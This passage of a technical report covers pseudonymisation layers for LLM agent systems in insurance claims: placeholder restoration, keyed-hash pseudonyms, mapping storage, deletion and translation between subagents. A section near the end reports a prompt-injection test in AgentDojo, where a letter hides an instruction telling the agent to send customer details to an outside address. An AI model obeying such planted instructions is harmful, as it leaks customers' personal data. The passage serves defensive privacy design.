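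CAMP, however, replaces names only once the details have become risky in combination. Each type of detail has a weight w, and the score after each turn is the sum of w × (1 + 0.3d), where d is the number of other types seen so far in the session. A name has a weight of 0.60 and a place 0.50. Once Maria has given her name and mentioned Freiburg, the score is 1.10 × 1.3 = 1.43. If she then mentions a medical condition, which has a weight of 0.85, the score rises to 1.95 × 1.6 = 3.12. This exceeds the main threshold of 2.0, so CAMP rewrites the whole conversation with invented values before sending it to the model again.

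Panjwani tested this on four synthetic conversations of seven to ten turns. A standard tool that examined each message separately exposed three to six types of personal detail per conversation. By his count, CAMP exposed none, and it started rewriting between turns 2 and 5. He reports that the model's answers remained coherent and contained no leftover invented values, but he gives no utility score.

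The count of zero can only apply to the rewritten conversations. Below the threshold, CAMP forwards messages unchanged, so the model provider may already have Maria's real name. The rewriting could even reveal the mapping, because someone with the provider's logs could compare the two versions of the conversation and find "Clara Vogt" where "Maria Keller" used to be.

In an agent system, late replacement would also cause false splits. The main agent would now use the name Clara Vogt for her, while a saved note or a subagent's instructions might still contain the name Maria Keller. An agent system should therefore use the pseudonym from the first message onward.

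CAMP makes an exception for bank account numbers and a few similar identifiers, which it always replaces with a fixed marker such as BLOCKED. The planner could not choose between Maria's account and Jonas's if both had that marker. An agent that makes payments needs a separate, restorable pseudonym for each account.

### How often placeholders survive a model's answer

A planner often rewrites text, and in doing so it may alter, omit or invent placeholders. The October 2026 benchmark measured this with two open models, Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (12 billion). Each model wrote a summary and a reply letter for 190 documents in each of two languages, for a total of 1,520 answers. The target was to restore at least 99% of the placeholders correctly.

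| Result for the benchmark's engine | UK English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| All placeholders restored, worse model | 99.99% | 98.86% |
| Name placeholders restored, worse model | 99.97% | 94.58% |
| Invented placeholders, Qwen | 21 | 85 |
| Invented placeholders, Gemma | 0 | 0 |

In English, only one placeholder failed in 760 answers. The models altered 65 others, for instance by changing their brackets or capitals, but the engine still recognised them. An earlier, stricter version lost a few placeholders whose brackets the model had dropped. Software that accepts such variations must still read the whole number, or it will find PERSON_1 inside PERSON_12 and restore the wrong name.

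Russian surnames change with grammatical case, and most of the Russian failures occurred because the software that adapts them produced a wrong form, such as a plural, or because the engine had stored the name wrongly. The models had little to do with these failures. An insurer that writes to customers in such a language would need to test restoration in that language separately.

The 106 invented placeholders all came from Qwen, about one for every seven of its answers. In most of the saved examples, Qwen refers to a second organisation, ORG_2, that the document doesn't mention. When Deußer and colleagues replaced "Europe" in a question about Nobel laureates, the model similarly answered with a blank for the country's name instead of a country.

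No software can restore an invented placeholder, so the layer should stop any tool call that contains one. Consecutive numbers make invented placeholders more dangerous, because the model might invent PERSON_9 before the layer assigns it to a real customer, and the invented reference would then resolve to that customer's name. Numbers that are hard to guess avoid this, and the next section covers how to generate them.

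The restoration rates also leave out some errors that matter to an agent. They cover only the placeholders that appear in an answer, so a summary that omits Jonas does not lower them. With another tool's XML-style tags and prompt, Qwen dropped the tags completely in more than half of its answers. The benchmark does not check whether each value was restored in the right place. A summary that swapped PERSON_7 and PERSON_8 would pass, although a payment based on it would go to the wrong customer. Larger commercial models may treat placeholders differently from the two small models tested.

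### Summaries, pauses and files

Long tasks often involve more text than a model can read at once. The agent then replaces older messages with a summary, usually written by a model. The benchmark's English results suggest that the placeholders in such a summary will mostly remain usable. The greater risk is that the summary leaves a person out or attaches a fact to the wrong person. For example, the summary "Both customers have hail damage, and the smaller claim is approved" contains no placeholders, so it doesn't identify either customer.

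The layer can reduce this risk by keeping a short list of the people in the task, separate from the text that the model summarises. For the hail claims, it might read "PERSON_7: claimant, estimate 1,840 euros, ACCOUNT_2" and "PERSON_8: claimant, estimate 2,310 euros, ACCOUNT_5". After each summary, the layer adds the list again and checks that every placeholder in the summary exists in the mapping table. The amounts should come from the tool results so that the list doesn't repeat mistakes in the summary.

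Pausing a task can also break the link between a person and their pseudonym. Suppose the agent stops on Friday because the garage has not sent a photograph, and resumes on Monday on another server. If the mapping table existed only in the first server's memory, nobody can convert PERSON_7 back to Maria's name. If the last number assigned is also lost, the layer may give PERSON_7 to the next customer, and the agent's old notes about Maria will then appear to describe that customer. The layer has to save both the table and the last number assigned with the task, and load them before the agent reads anything new.

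CAMP's mapping would be lost if such a pause ended the session. Chen and colleagues store theirs in a database on the user's device so that they can restore the same values in later sessions. The benchmark's engine keeps its mapping in an encrypted file. A task that pauses needs at least a saved mapping. References meant to outlive the session raise further questions, which a later section covers.

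Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) applies the same idea to tools. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is an open standard for connecting agents to other systems. Anthropic proposes that the agent write a program to call the tools, so that large results need not pass through the model. In the example that Obot's *Building with MCP* reproduces, a customer record reaches the model with EMAIL_1, PHONE_1 and NAME_1 in place of the real details.

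The MCP client, the software that connects the agent to its tools, restores the real values when the program passes the record to another tool. According to mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), which quotes Anthropic's post, real names and contact details can move from a Google spreadsheet to Salesforce, a customer database, without passing through the model. Fixed rules can also limit where the data may go.

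Such a program could also use the customer number to join Maria's estimate with her account. But the example record leaves its Salesforce number readable, and that number links the customer's records even if NAME_1 changes, just as an unchanged ACCOUNT_2 would.

The post also recommends that agents save intermediate results in files so they can resume work later. If those files contain NAME_1, the client has to keep its lookup table for as long as the files exist.

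### Typed placeholders or invented names

PERSON_7 and Clara Vogt work equally well in the hail example, but they may affect a model differently. Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of substitute on 200 agent tasks, using a 32-billion-parameter model. A judge model scored the agent's helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Condition | Helpfulness | Loss | Exact identifiers in the agent's final action |
|---|---|---|---|
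| No protection | 2.42 | – | 13.7% |
| Typed placeholders, Presidio detector | 2.25 | 0.17 | 2.8% |
| Typed placeholders, learned detector | 2.21 | 0.21 | 3.1% |
| Typed placeholders, transformer detector | 2.10 | 0.32 | 2.7% |
| Dummy values, rules and name recognition | 1.69 | 0.73 | 2.1% |

The dummy values reduced helpfulness by more than twice as much as the worst of the typed placeholders did, and gave about the same protection. Ma and colleagues think the agent treated the dummy values as real and acted on them incorrectly. An invented email address, for example, looks like one the agent can use.

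The dummy values were used with a different detector, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format. Over-redaction is unlikely to explain the lower helpfulness score, because on the same benchmark's records that detector left 91% of the non-sensitive text intact, while the learned detector left 75% and scored much higher on helpfulness. The test also covered all kinds of identifiers, so invented names alone might reduce helpfulness less than invented addresses and numbers.

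Invented values did much better in *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (Serenari and Lee, 2025). Its system, LOPSIDED, runs a small model on the user's device to choose replacements intended to leave the answer unchanged. For a question about the weather in Palo Alto, it might substitute nearby San Jose. A second step puts "Palo Alto" back into the answer, so the user reads San Jose's weather labelled as Palo Alto's. This is probably harmless for the weather but would be a serious fault in an insurance claim that depends on where it hailed.

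LOPSIDED leaves a detail in place if replacing it would change the answer. To test it, Serenari and Lee took 866 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and three annotators marked which names and places mattered to the answer. The annotators judged that 61% of the people's names could be replaced safely, but only 8% of the cities and countries. LOPSIDED replaced details that mattered about a fifth as often as earlier methods did. A judge model scored the answers to unprotected prompts 9.32 and LOPSIDED's answers 0.13 points lower.

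This success comes partly from leaving relevant details unprotected. An insurer could not accept that for Maria's name, which is relevant to the payment but which the planner doesn't need to read. The test also used only the first message of each conversation, so it doesn't show whether a replacement stays the same from one message to the next.

Typed placeholders can also make answers worse. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) used judge models to compare answers to original prompts with answers to redacted ones. The judges preferred the answers to the original prompts in 75% to 80% of cases, although the samples contained only 20 to 50 prompts and the models were small. These figures count preferences, so they don't distinguish a slightly vaguer answer from a useless one. Telling the model about the placeholders may not help. Deußer and colleagues added a sentence explaining that the prompt was anonymised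 and found no consistent improvement.

Typed placeholders are a better default than invented names for an agent that acts on its text. Ma and colleagues' results suggest this, and failed restorations are easier to notice. A letter that begins "Dear PERSON_7" is obviously wrong, but one addressed to Clara Vogt may reach Maria before anyone sees the error. Invented names are also harder to restore, because the model may shorten them to "Clara" or "Ms Vogt", and a real customer may have the same name. A typed placeholder hides whether a German letter should address Maria as "Frau" or "Herr", but the layer can add the salutation when it restores her name.

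Invented names are more useful where the text has to read naturally, as in a draft letter that a model is polishing for tone. They also help hide a real name that the detector missed, since a reader cannot easily tell which names are real. An insurer that uses them should check that no invented name belongs to a customer, and should use typed placeholders for account numbers and email addresses.

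## Generating pseudonyms and protecting the mapping

The layer can generate the number in Maria's pseudonym, PERSON_7, by counting upwards, drawing at random, or calculating it from data it already holds about her. The method determines whether a second server would give her the same pseudonym, and what a thief would have to steal to find her name.

### Five ways to make a pseudonym

ENISA compares five basic methods in *Pseudonymisation techniques and best practices*. In all of them, two different identifiers must never get the same pseudonym, because then nobody could tell which identifier to restore.

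A counter gives the first person the pseudonym 1, the next person 2, and so on. A random token is a randomly chosen number recorded in a lookup table. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, always gives the same string for the same text, and can't be calculated backwards. A keyed hash adds a secret key to that calculation. Encryption also uses a secret key, but anyone who has the key can recover the original text.

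| Method | Can the layer repeat it? | Can someone reverse it? | Is it open to guessing? | How to rotate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Only with the table | With the table | Not from the number, but it shows the order of appearance | Start a new table without reusing numbers |
| Random token | Only with the table | With the table | No | Start a new table |
| Plain hash | Yes, and so can anyone else | With a list of likely names | Yes | There is no secret to change |
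| Keyed hash | Yes, with the key | With the table, or by using the key on every known person | Not without the key | Change the key |
| Encryption | Yes, with the key, if it is deterministic | With the key | Not without the key | Change the key, and keep the old one while old records need restoring |

ENISA's *Deploying Pseudonymisation Techniques* (2022) calls counters and plain hashes weak and keyed hashes robust. It criticizes counters for not scaling. Every server has to consult the same table before issuing a number, and random tokens have the same problem.

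### What a counter reveals

If the insurer numbers all its customers with one counter, the numbers show who appeared first. Suppose one new customer becomes PERSON_4100 on Monday and another becomes PERSON_4350 on Friday. Anyone who sees both can tell that about 250 people contacted the agent for the first time that week.

Restarting the counter in every session hides this, but then PERSON_1 is Maria in one session and Jonas Brandt in the next. This is harmless only while the sessions stay separate. If the agent saves the note "PERSON_1 is owed 1,840 euros" in Maria's session and reads it in Jonas's, it treats the two customers as one. Anyone who searches a log covering both sessions has the same problem.

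A session label, as in S183_PERSON_1, distinguishes a pseudonym from those in other sessions. Ma and colleagues propose tokens that combine a random value with a counter. The random value separates the sessions, but the counter still shows the order in which values appeared within each session. Fully random numbers hide that order too, and they make it very unlikely that a placeholder the planner invents will belong to a real customer.

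A counter is still a reasonable choice for a single task that leaves no notes behind. Its numbers are short, and an observer learns little from the order of appearance that isn't already clear from the text.

### Reversing a plain hash

Suppose the insurer replaces each name with its hash, using SHA-256, a common hash function that anyone can run. A log reader cannot calculate "Maria Keller" from the hash, but they can hash every name in a phone book or a leaked customer file and look for the results in the log. When they hash "Maria Keller", the result matches the hash that replaced her name.

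ENISA timed this attack on IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. An ordinary laptop searched all 4.3 billion addresses in the older IPv4 format in 2 minutes and 16 seconds, or about 32 million a second. At that speed, it could try every combination of 10,000 first names and 100,000 surnames in about half a minute. An attacker with many pseudonyms to reverse can save the results and look up each pseudonym, though the results for all IPv4 addresses would take up 128 GB.

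Hashing Maria's customer number instead of her name would make the attack easier, since there are only 200,000 customers. Shortening the hash doesn't help either, because the attacker can shorten theirs in the same way. Companies still rely on plain hashes. According to ENISA, service providers often share hashed email addresses with third parties, for instance to find customers they have in common. The world had an estimated 4.7 billion email accounts, only slightly more than the number of IPv4 addresses.

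A keyed hash stops this attack because the log reader cannot calculate hashes without the key. The key must be impossible to guess, or the attacker can try likely keys instead of likely names. Sixteen random bytes are enough, but an attacker could guess a company slogan. Developers sometimes call this key a "salt", which is confusing because an ordinary salt need not be secret, and a salt that the attacker knows does not protect Maria's name.

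An attacker may also be able to use the key without stealing it. Suppose a colleague with access to the logs opens a chat with the agent, types "I'm asking about Maria Keller's claim", and checks which pseudonym appears in the log. If Maria has a permanent pseudonym, the colleague can now find all her records. A lookup table of random tokens is just as vulnerable to this attack. With session pseudonyms, the colleague learns only Maria's pseudonym for that chat.

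### A keyed hash for each scope

The insurer can give every scope its own pseudonyms from a single master key:

1. Generate a master key of 32 random bytes and store it where neither the agent nor the log readers can reach it.
2. Give each scope a name that the insurer will never use again, such as "session-0183". If each subagent has its own pseudonyms, add the subagent, as in "session-0183/payment".
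3. Calculate a scope key from the master key and the scope name: K_scope = HKDF(K_master, scope name). HKDF is a standard function for making many keys from one. Someone who obtains a scope key cannot work out the master key or any other scope key from it.
4. Apply a keyed hash to the type of identifier and the internal person number: h = HMAC(K_scope, "person" ‖ 20417). HMAC is the most widely used keyed hash, and ‖ means that one value follows the other.
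5. Keep the first 64 bits of h, which is 16 characters when written in hexadecimal, and put PERSON_ in front.
6. Save the pseudonym and the person number in the table for that scope, so that the layer can restore the name later.

With invented results, the table for two sessions might look like this:

| Scope name | Maria Keller, number 20417 | Jonas Brandt, number 31882 |
|---|---|---|
| session-0183 | PERSON_4be19c07a2d6f358 | PERSON_e07352bd91c84af6 |
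| session-0377 | PERSON_90d3f8217c5ae64b | PERSON_1fa86e40c9b2d573 |

Account and policy numbers can go through the same steps, with "account" or "policy" in place of "person". To rotate the pseudonyms, the layer only needs a new scope name. All of Maria's pseudonyms then change together, so an old ACCOUNT_2 cannot link her new session to the previous one.

The person number is a better input than the name, because two customers called Maria Keller would otherwise get the same pseudonym, and one who married and changed her name would get a second. *Veil-Then-Reveal* removes differences in spacing and capital letters before hashing names, but this is not enough to match "M. Keller" with "Maria Keller". People who aren't customers, such as the owner of the garage, have no number, so the layer has to assign them one for the task.

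*Veil-Then-Reveal* derives its session keys in the same way, from a master key and a session identifier. It then makes one key for names and another for values such as phone numbers. It uses a keyed hash to pick an invented name from a list, rather than including the hash in the pseudonym.

A pseudonym's scope can also be accidental. pkg.go.dev's *pii* (2026), a software package that removes personal data before an agent saves text to memory, uses keyed hashes to produce placeholders. If the developer doesn't set a key, the package generates a random one each time the program starts. Maria then keeps one placeholder across all her sessions until the server restarts, after which her new notes no longer match her old ones. Two servers running side by side would also give her different placeholders. This default therefore gives an insurer neither session pseudonyms nor permanent ones.

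### How long a pseudonym has to be

Shortening a hash can give two people the same pseudonym, which is called a collision. Among 10,000 people there are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. A 32-bit pseudonym has about 4.29 billion possible values, so the expected number of matching pairs is 49,995,000 / 4.29 billion, or about 0.0116. The chance of at least one match is 1 − e^(−0.0116), or about 1.2%. With 64 bits, the chance falls to about 1 in 370 billion.

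The risk grows with the square of the number of people. For all 200,000 customers, 32 bits would produce between four and five matching pairs on average, with a 99% chance of at least one. At 64 bits, the chance of any match is about one in a billion.

Session pseudonyms can be shorter because each session involves few people, but the chance of a collision grows with the number of sessions. If 20 people appear in each of a million sessions, 32-bit pseudonyms give about a 4% chance that two people share a pseudonym in at least one session.

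A collision gives two people the same pseudonym, which is a false merge. It also leaves one entry in the table where restoration needs two. If the layer overwrote Maria's entry with Jonas's, it would address her letter to him.

A layer that keeps a table can detect a collision when it adds the second person. *Veil-Then-Reveal* resolves collisions by changing an extra number in the hash until it gets an unused name. This step matters more there than in most systems because a list of invented names is much shorter than the set of 64-bit numbers. With 10,000 names and 100 people in a session, the chance of at least one repeat would be about 39%.

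However, such retries make the result depend on who appeared first. If one server processes Maria before Jonas and another does the reverse, the same name could stand for Maria on the first server and Jonas on the second. The insurer can avoid this by using 64 bits and stopping with an error in the unlikely event of a match.

### Encryption instead of a table

Encryption cannot produce collisions as long as the key stays the same, because each pseudonym must decrypt to one original. It also doesn't need a table, so servers share only the key. But anyone who steals the key can reverse every pseudonym made with it, while someone who steals the key for a keyed hash also needs a list of customer numbers to try.

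The keys used to create and reverse pseudonyms both have to be secret. Some encryption systems use a public key to encrypt and a private one to decrypt. ENISA advises against using these systems in deterministic form for pseudonyms, because anyone could encrypt a list of likely names with the public key and look for matches among the pseudonyms.

Ordinary encryption turns even a short number into a long string. Format-preserving encryption keeps the original form, so a six-digit customer number becomes another six-digit number. That is easier to read, but with 200,000 customers and a million possible numbers, a number the planner invented would have a one in five chance of belonging to a real person. ENISA also says this kind of encryption may be weak when there are too few possible values.

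*Veil-Then-Reveal* uses format-preserving encryption for phone numbers, payment cards and dates. Encrypting the digits of a date directly would usually produce an invalid one, such as the 83rd day of the 47th month. The system therefore numbers the 73,049 days from 1900 to 2099, encrypts the day's number, repeats the encryption until the result falls within that range, and converts it back into a date. This raised the share of valid dates from 0.3% to 88.4%.

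### What a thief can recover

Ma and colleagues tested how much an attacker could recover from a reference version of their mapping, in which each session has its own table and its own credential, which a program presents to prove that it may restore values. They measured the share of pseudonyms that the attacker could match with real values, first in the session under attack and then in the others.

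| What the attacker has | Recovered in that session | Recovered in other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms only | 0% | 0% |
| The log of restorations | 0% | 0% |
| Half of the session's table | 50% | 0% |
| The session's whole table | 100% | 0% |
| The session's credential | 100% | 0% |
| The master seed | 100% | 100% |

The master seed is the secret behind all the sessions, like the master key in the construction above. These figures follow largely from the design, so they are best read as a check that the separation between sessions works as intended. Ma and colleagues present them as an analysis of a reference design, not a measurement of a system in use. A real system could fail in other ways, for example if an administrator's account could open every table.

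The test measures whether an attacker can recover real values, not whether an observer can link records. If Maria were PERSON_7 in all 12 messages, an attacker who had only the pseudonyms could link all 12 and still score 0%. Ma and colleagues warn separately that tokens do not guarantee unlinkability if information about the sessions leaks, and that reusing a set of tokens can link repeated mentions of a person.

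The zeros for other sessions also depend on each session using new pseudonyms. If Maria were PERSON_7 in both June and September, a thief with the June table could recognise her in the September records without opening the September table.

### Storing the table and controlling restoration

The insurer must keep the tables and keys apart from the text they protect. ENISA says the two should never be in the same file, and that the insurer should encrypt the tables and keys, restrict access to them and erase any copies on insecure media. If the insurer has to share a table with another company, ENISA recommends protecting the table as carefully as an encryption key.

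Ma and colleagues recommend envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the table and a second key encrypts that key. The second key can stay in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them. A thief who copies the disk then gets only the encrypted table and the encrypted key.

*SurrogateShield* encrypts the mapping table for each conversation, but it also keeps two versions of the conversation, one with real names for the user and one with substitutes for the model. This prevents real names from building up in what the model reads. But anyone who obtained both versions could work out the mapping, a risk that is easy to overlook and also applies to CAMP's rewritten conversations. The version with real names therefore needs the same protection as the table.

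A subagent's access to the mapping should depend on its job. The document subagent never has to restore original values, so it needs no credential. The payment subagent doesn't need one either, because the layer restores the account number after the subagent sends the transfer. Ma and colleagues recommend credentials that expire quickly and work for only one session.

An attacker who cannot steal a credential may instead trick the agent into triggering a restoration. A letter to the insurer could contain a hidden instruction to send the customer's details to an outside address, and the layer might restore the real values in the outgoing message. Ma and colleagues tested 74 combinations of tasks and planted instructions of this kind in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools. The attack succeeded in 74.3% of cases without protection, in 68.9% when the layer restored values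 for any recipient, and still in 63.5% when it restored them only for recipients the user had named.

With so few cases, these differences could be due to chance. The layer did little to stop the agent from obeying the attacker, but the attacker usually received a placeholder. This is a good reason for the insurer to restore account numbers only in transfers to the bank and to refuse any other request.

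The system should record each restoration in a log that nobody can alter, with the time, the pseudonym, the program that requested it and the tool that received the real value. The entry should omit the real value itself and Maria's customer number. Including the number would link all her session pseudonyms and turn the log into another mapping table. The log cannot prevent misuse, but it can help auditors detect it, for example when someone restores 5,000 names on a Sunday night.

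### What deletion achieves

The EDPB (2025) gives a lookup table and a secret key as examples of the extra information that reconnects data to a person. An insurer that wants to break this connection may therefore have to delete both.

Deleting every copy of the table is enough to prevent anyone from calculating the name behind a random token. With the keyed construction, deleting the table protects Maria only against someone who would have stolen the table and nothing else. As long as the master key exists, the insurer can take the scope name "session-0183" from its session log, recalculate the scope key, and apply it to all 200,000 customer numbers. One of the results will match the pseudonym in the old records. A laptop like ENISA's could do this in about a second, and a thief with the master key and a customer list could do it too.

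The insurer can solve this by adding a random value to each scope when it starts, so that K_scope = HKDF(K_master, scope name ‖ random value). It stores the random value with the table and later deletes the value, the table and the scope key together. The master key can then no longer regenerate that session's pseudonyms, but it still works for every other session. The insurer could instead replace the master key at intervals and destroy the old one, which would end restoration for all the sessions that used it. *Veil-Then-Reveal* doesn't have this problem, because it keeps no keys after a session ends.

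Backups can undo any of these deletions. If the insurer deletes a table in July but keeps its June backups for a year, it can restore the names until the following June. Backups of tables and random values therefore need the same deletion date as the originals.

Deleting too early causes other problems. A bank may return Maria's payment weeks after the session, and nobody could then look up the person in the agent's notes. ENISA adds that an organisation may have to restore identities to warn people about a data breach or answer their GDPR requests. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, people keep their rights to access and transfer pseudonymised data unless the organisation shows that it cannot identify them. An insurer that can still regenerate Maria's pseudonyms would find that hard to show.

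For the hail claim, the insurer could keep the mapping until the claim is closed and the deadline for disputing it has passed, then delete it. It should delete or rewrite the agent's notes at the same time, since a note about PERSON_4be19c07a2d6f358 is of little use to the agent once nobody can identify that person.

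## Passing records between subagents and between sessions

Maria's pseudonym crosses a boundary when the main agent hands work to a subagent, or when it saves a note in one session and reads it in another. The insurer can keep the pseudonym unchanged, which links the records on both sides. If the insurer replaces it, some component needs a record that both pseudonyms refer to her.

### Shared, separate and partly shared pseudonyms

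In June, Maria's neighbour photographed the hail, and the document subagent reads his statement along with her claim. The insurer could organise the pseudonyms in three ways. (The numbers here are short to keep the examples readable.)

| Design | Maria's pseudonyms | What someone with both subagents' records can join by pseudonym | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | PERSON_7 for all three agents | Everything about everyone | One missed name identifies that person in every agent's records |
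| Separate sets with a translation service | PERSON_7 for the main agent, PERSON_12 for the document subagent, PERSON_31 for the payment subagent | Nothing | The task stops if a translation fails |
| Partly shared set | PERSON_7 for all three agents, while the neighbour's pseudonym belongs to the document subagent alone | Everything about Maria, nothing about the neighbour | Someone has to decide who belongs in the shared part |

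A partly shared set of pseudonyms protects bystanders but does little to protect Maria, because she is the person the agents must coordinate about. This hardly matters for a hail claim, but in September it would put her medical details and bank account under one pseudonym, so the insurer has a good reason to use separate sets for health claims.

Separate sets protect less than the table shows, because both subagents report to the main agent. If the document subagent reports Maria's diagnosis, the main agent's records contain both the diagnosis and the payment under PERSON_7, so anyone who reads the log can link them. The subagent should return only what the next step requires, such as "covered, 312.40 euros". According to *GAMA* (2025), *EPEAgents* follows this principle by sharing only information relevant to the task and to the particular agent.

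### From the main agent to the document subagent and back

With separate sets, Maria's hail claim would travel as follows:

1. The main agent writes: "Read the garage's estimate for PERSON_7 and report the total."
2. The translation service looks up PERSON_7 in the main agent's table and finds internal number 20417. It looks up that number in the document subagent's table, finds PERSON_12, and changes the message.
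3. The subagent opens the estimate. The pseudonymising layer recognises "Maria Keller" as number 20417 and shows the subagent PERSON_12.
4. The subagent answers: "PERSON_12: 1,840 euros."
5. The service changes this to "PERSON_7: 1,840 euros" and delivers it to the main agent.
6. The main agent asks the payment subagent to pay PERSON_7, and the service changes the name to PERSON_31.

Each agent sees only its own pseudonym for Maria, provided that the service translates everything that crosses the boundary, including file names and attachments. If a file name like "estimate_PERSON_7.pdf" were left untranslated, the document subagent would see both pseudonyms together and could link them. If the service can't translate a pseudonym, it should hold the message back, because passing the original through would create the same link.

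An agent system that automatically starts several subagents from one template should give each its own scope name, so that they don't all get the same pseudonym for each person. Curity's *Pairwise Subject Identifiers* describes a similar problem in login software, where registering many applications from one template could give them all the same scope and therefore the same pseudonym for each user. Curity prevents this by using each application's own ID as its scope.

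### When two subagents discover the same person

The insurer also sends an assessor, Stefan Huber, to look at the car. He isn't a customer, so he isn't in any table. The document subagent opens his report while the payment subagent opens his invoice for 180 euros.

With one shared set, the first request should create a pseudonym for Huber and the second should find it. But if two servers check the table at the same moment, both find nothing and each creates an entry. Huber becomes PERSON_40 and PERSON_41, which is a false split. Looking up a person and creating an entry if there is none therefore has to be a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

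With separate sets, Huber should have two pseudonyms, but both must map to the same internal number. If the service creates two numbers for him, the main agent will read that PERSON_71 inspected the car and PERSON_72 charged 180 euros, and it cannot check whether the same person did both.

When subagents share only part of their sets, Huber starts as a private entry in each one, and nobody knows he should be shared until both subagents have written about him. The service can then move him to the shared part, but it must keep his old pseudonyms as aliases so that earlier messages still make sense.

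If the invoice says only "S. Huber", the service can handle the uncertainty as it would for "M. Keller", in this case by comparing the tax numbers on the two documents.

### PEEPLL and the shared table

A single table of everyone's names is an attractive target for thieves. In *PEEPLL*, Zimmer, Petersen and colleagues (2019) describe a way to keep pseudonyms consistent across many sources without putting any names in the central table. They designed it for security monitoring and for medical institutions that share patient data, but it also fits subagents well.

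Each data source has a component called a depositor, which replaces identifiers before the data leaves. In the insurer's system, the depositors would be the pseudonymising layers in front of the subagents. All depositors share a secret key k. To get a pseudonym for Huber, a depositor calculates the keyed hash T = MAC(k, "Stefan Huber") and sends T to a central vault. If T is already in the vault's table, the vault returns the pseudonym stored with it. Otherwise, it draws a new random pseudonym and stores the pair.

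Both subagents therefore get the same pseudonym for Huber if both documents spell his name the same way. The vault can't recover his name because it doesn't have k. The depositor can't tell whether another has already asked about him, because the vault's response looks the same either way. But a vault operator who obtained k from any one depositor could test a list of names against the whole table.

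The vault can still count how often each entry is looked up. To hide this, Zimmer and colleagues propose that the depositor send a deliberately vague query that matches several entries. The vault returns all of them, and the depositor picks out the right one. If 1% of the other entries match by accident, a query on a table of 1,000 people would return about ten extra entries.

Vague queries create new problems. The depositor knows k, so it can guess the names behind the extra entries. Zimmer and colleagues suggest oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver takes one item from a list without seeing the others and without the sender learning which one it took, but this requires more computation and communication. When no entry matches, the depositor has to ask for a new one, which reveals to the depositor that the person is new and to the vault which entry the depositor wanted. Zimmer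 and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. An insurer that runs the vault itself probably gains little from vague queries, since they hide lookup counts from its own staff and expose other people's entries to the depositors.

PEEPLL also limits how long records remain linkable. At the start of each period, or epoch, the depositors derive a new tag t from k and calculate MAC(t, "Stefan Huber") instead, and the vault deletes its old table. Either action alone gives Huber a new pseudonym, so the limit holds even if only one side follows the rules. A second method counts how often the system has reused each pseudonym and replaces it once the count exceeds a budget.

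Neither method lines up with the start and end of an agent's task. An epoch ends for everyone at once, including customers whose claims are half finished, and a budget could run out between an estimate and a payment. An agent needs both session-based limits and a procedure for recovering a real identity, but Zimmer and colleagues exclude the first from their design and leave the second to future work. They implemented PEEPLL and measured its performance on event records, not on language model text.

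### Pairwise identifiers in online login

Login providers face a large version of the subagent problem, because millions of people could each use one account to log in to many websites. OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, has an option called a pairwise identifier. Safewhere's *Pairwise Pseudonymous Identifier (PPID)* quotes the definition, which says that the identifier identifies someone to one website and cannot be correlated with the identifier that another website receives. The International Telecommunication Union also publishes the standard as *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025).

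If Maria used one account to log in to the websites of her garage and her physiotherapist, each would receive a different identifier for her. Apereo's *Pairwise Identifiers* documents software in which the login server calculates a separate identifier for each "sector", and only the server should be able to reverse it. A sector can contain more than one website, so sites under the same administrative control can receive the same identifiers, according to Janssen's *Sector Identifier*.

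A sector works like a group of subagents that share a set of pseudonyms. The insurer could put the document subagent and a fraud-checking subagent in one sector and the payment subagent in another. This is an intermediate option that the three designs above don't include, because the insurer decides who shares a pseudonym by agent rather than by person.

With pairwise identifiers alone, the garage could not tell the physiotherapist which customer it meant without using Maria's name or some other detail about her. That is acceptable for unrelated websites, but subagents working on the same claim have to exchange results about her, so they also need a way to translate between their identifiers.

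### Converting a pseudonym without seeing it

Austria has run such a translation service on a national scale for two decades. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026), in *bPK#*, explain that its e-government law introduced a different personal identifier for each sector in 2004, and that private companies have been able to use these identifiers since 2018. A central authority encrypts a person's registration number with a secret key, then hashes the result together with the name of the sector:

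identifier = Hash(Encrypt(key, registration number), sector)

Only the authority can connect one person's identifiers in different sectors. If a municipal office has to send a person's file to the tax office, the authority gives the municipal office the tax office's identifier for that person, encrypted so that the municipal office can pass it on but not read it. An insurer could copy this feature by delivering translated messages directly to the subagent, as in the trace above.

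The authority answers more than 2.5 billion queries a year. It takes part in every login that uses these identifiers, so it learns who uses which service, when and how often. Krenn and colleagues warn that an attacker with read-only access to this data would obtain detailed profiles of millions of people. They propose letting users, and selected services within their own sector, calculate the identifiers themselves. A user would attach a proof that the identifier is genuine. The authority would then mainly handle links between sectors and identify individuals. On a mid-range computer from 2022, making an identifier and its proof took less than 5 milliseconds on average, and checking the proof took less than 10.

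A translation service can also convert pseudonyms without reading them. *Privacy for Distributed Databases via (Un)linkable Pseudonyms* (Camenisch and Lehmann, 2017) describes such a service for databases that use different pseudonyms for the same person. Camenisch and Lehmann wanted to avoid a converter that had to be fully trusted, because it could return false results or exploit what it learned from requests.

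As a small example of this kind of conversion, suppose Maria's secret number is 2, the document subagent's key is 3 and the payment subagent's key is 5. Each pseudonym is the secret number raised to the power of the subagent's key, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Maria's pseudonym is then 8 for the document subagent, since 2³ = 8, and 9 for the payment subagent, since 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 9.

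The converter has both keys. It can turn 8 into 9 by raising it to the ninth power, which gives 2²⁷. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so 2²⁷ equals 2⁵, which is 9. To hide the 8 from the converter, the sender first squares it, which gives 18. The converter raises 18 to the ninth power and gets 12. Raising 12 to the sixth power undoes the squaring and gives 9. The converter has handled only 18 and 12, neither of which is Maria's pseudonym.

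A real system uses very large numbers and a random power instead of squaring, or hides the pseudonym with encryption. *ScrambleDB* (Lehmann, 2019) uses encryption that only the receiving side can remove, so the sender doesn't learn the new pseudonym either. Its converter cannot determine whether two requests concern the same person.

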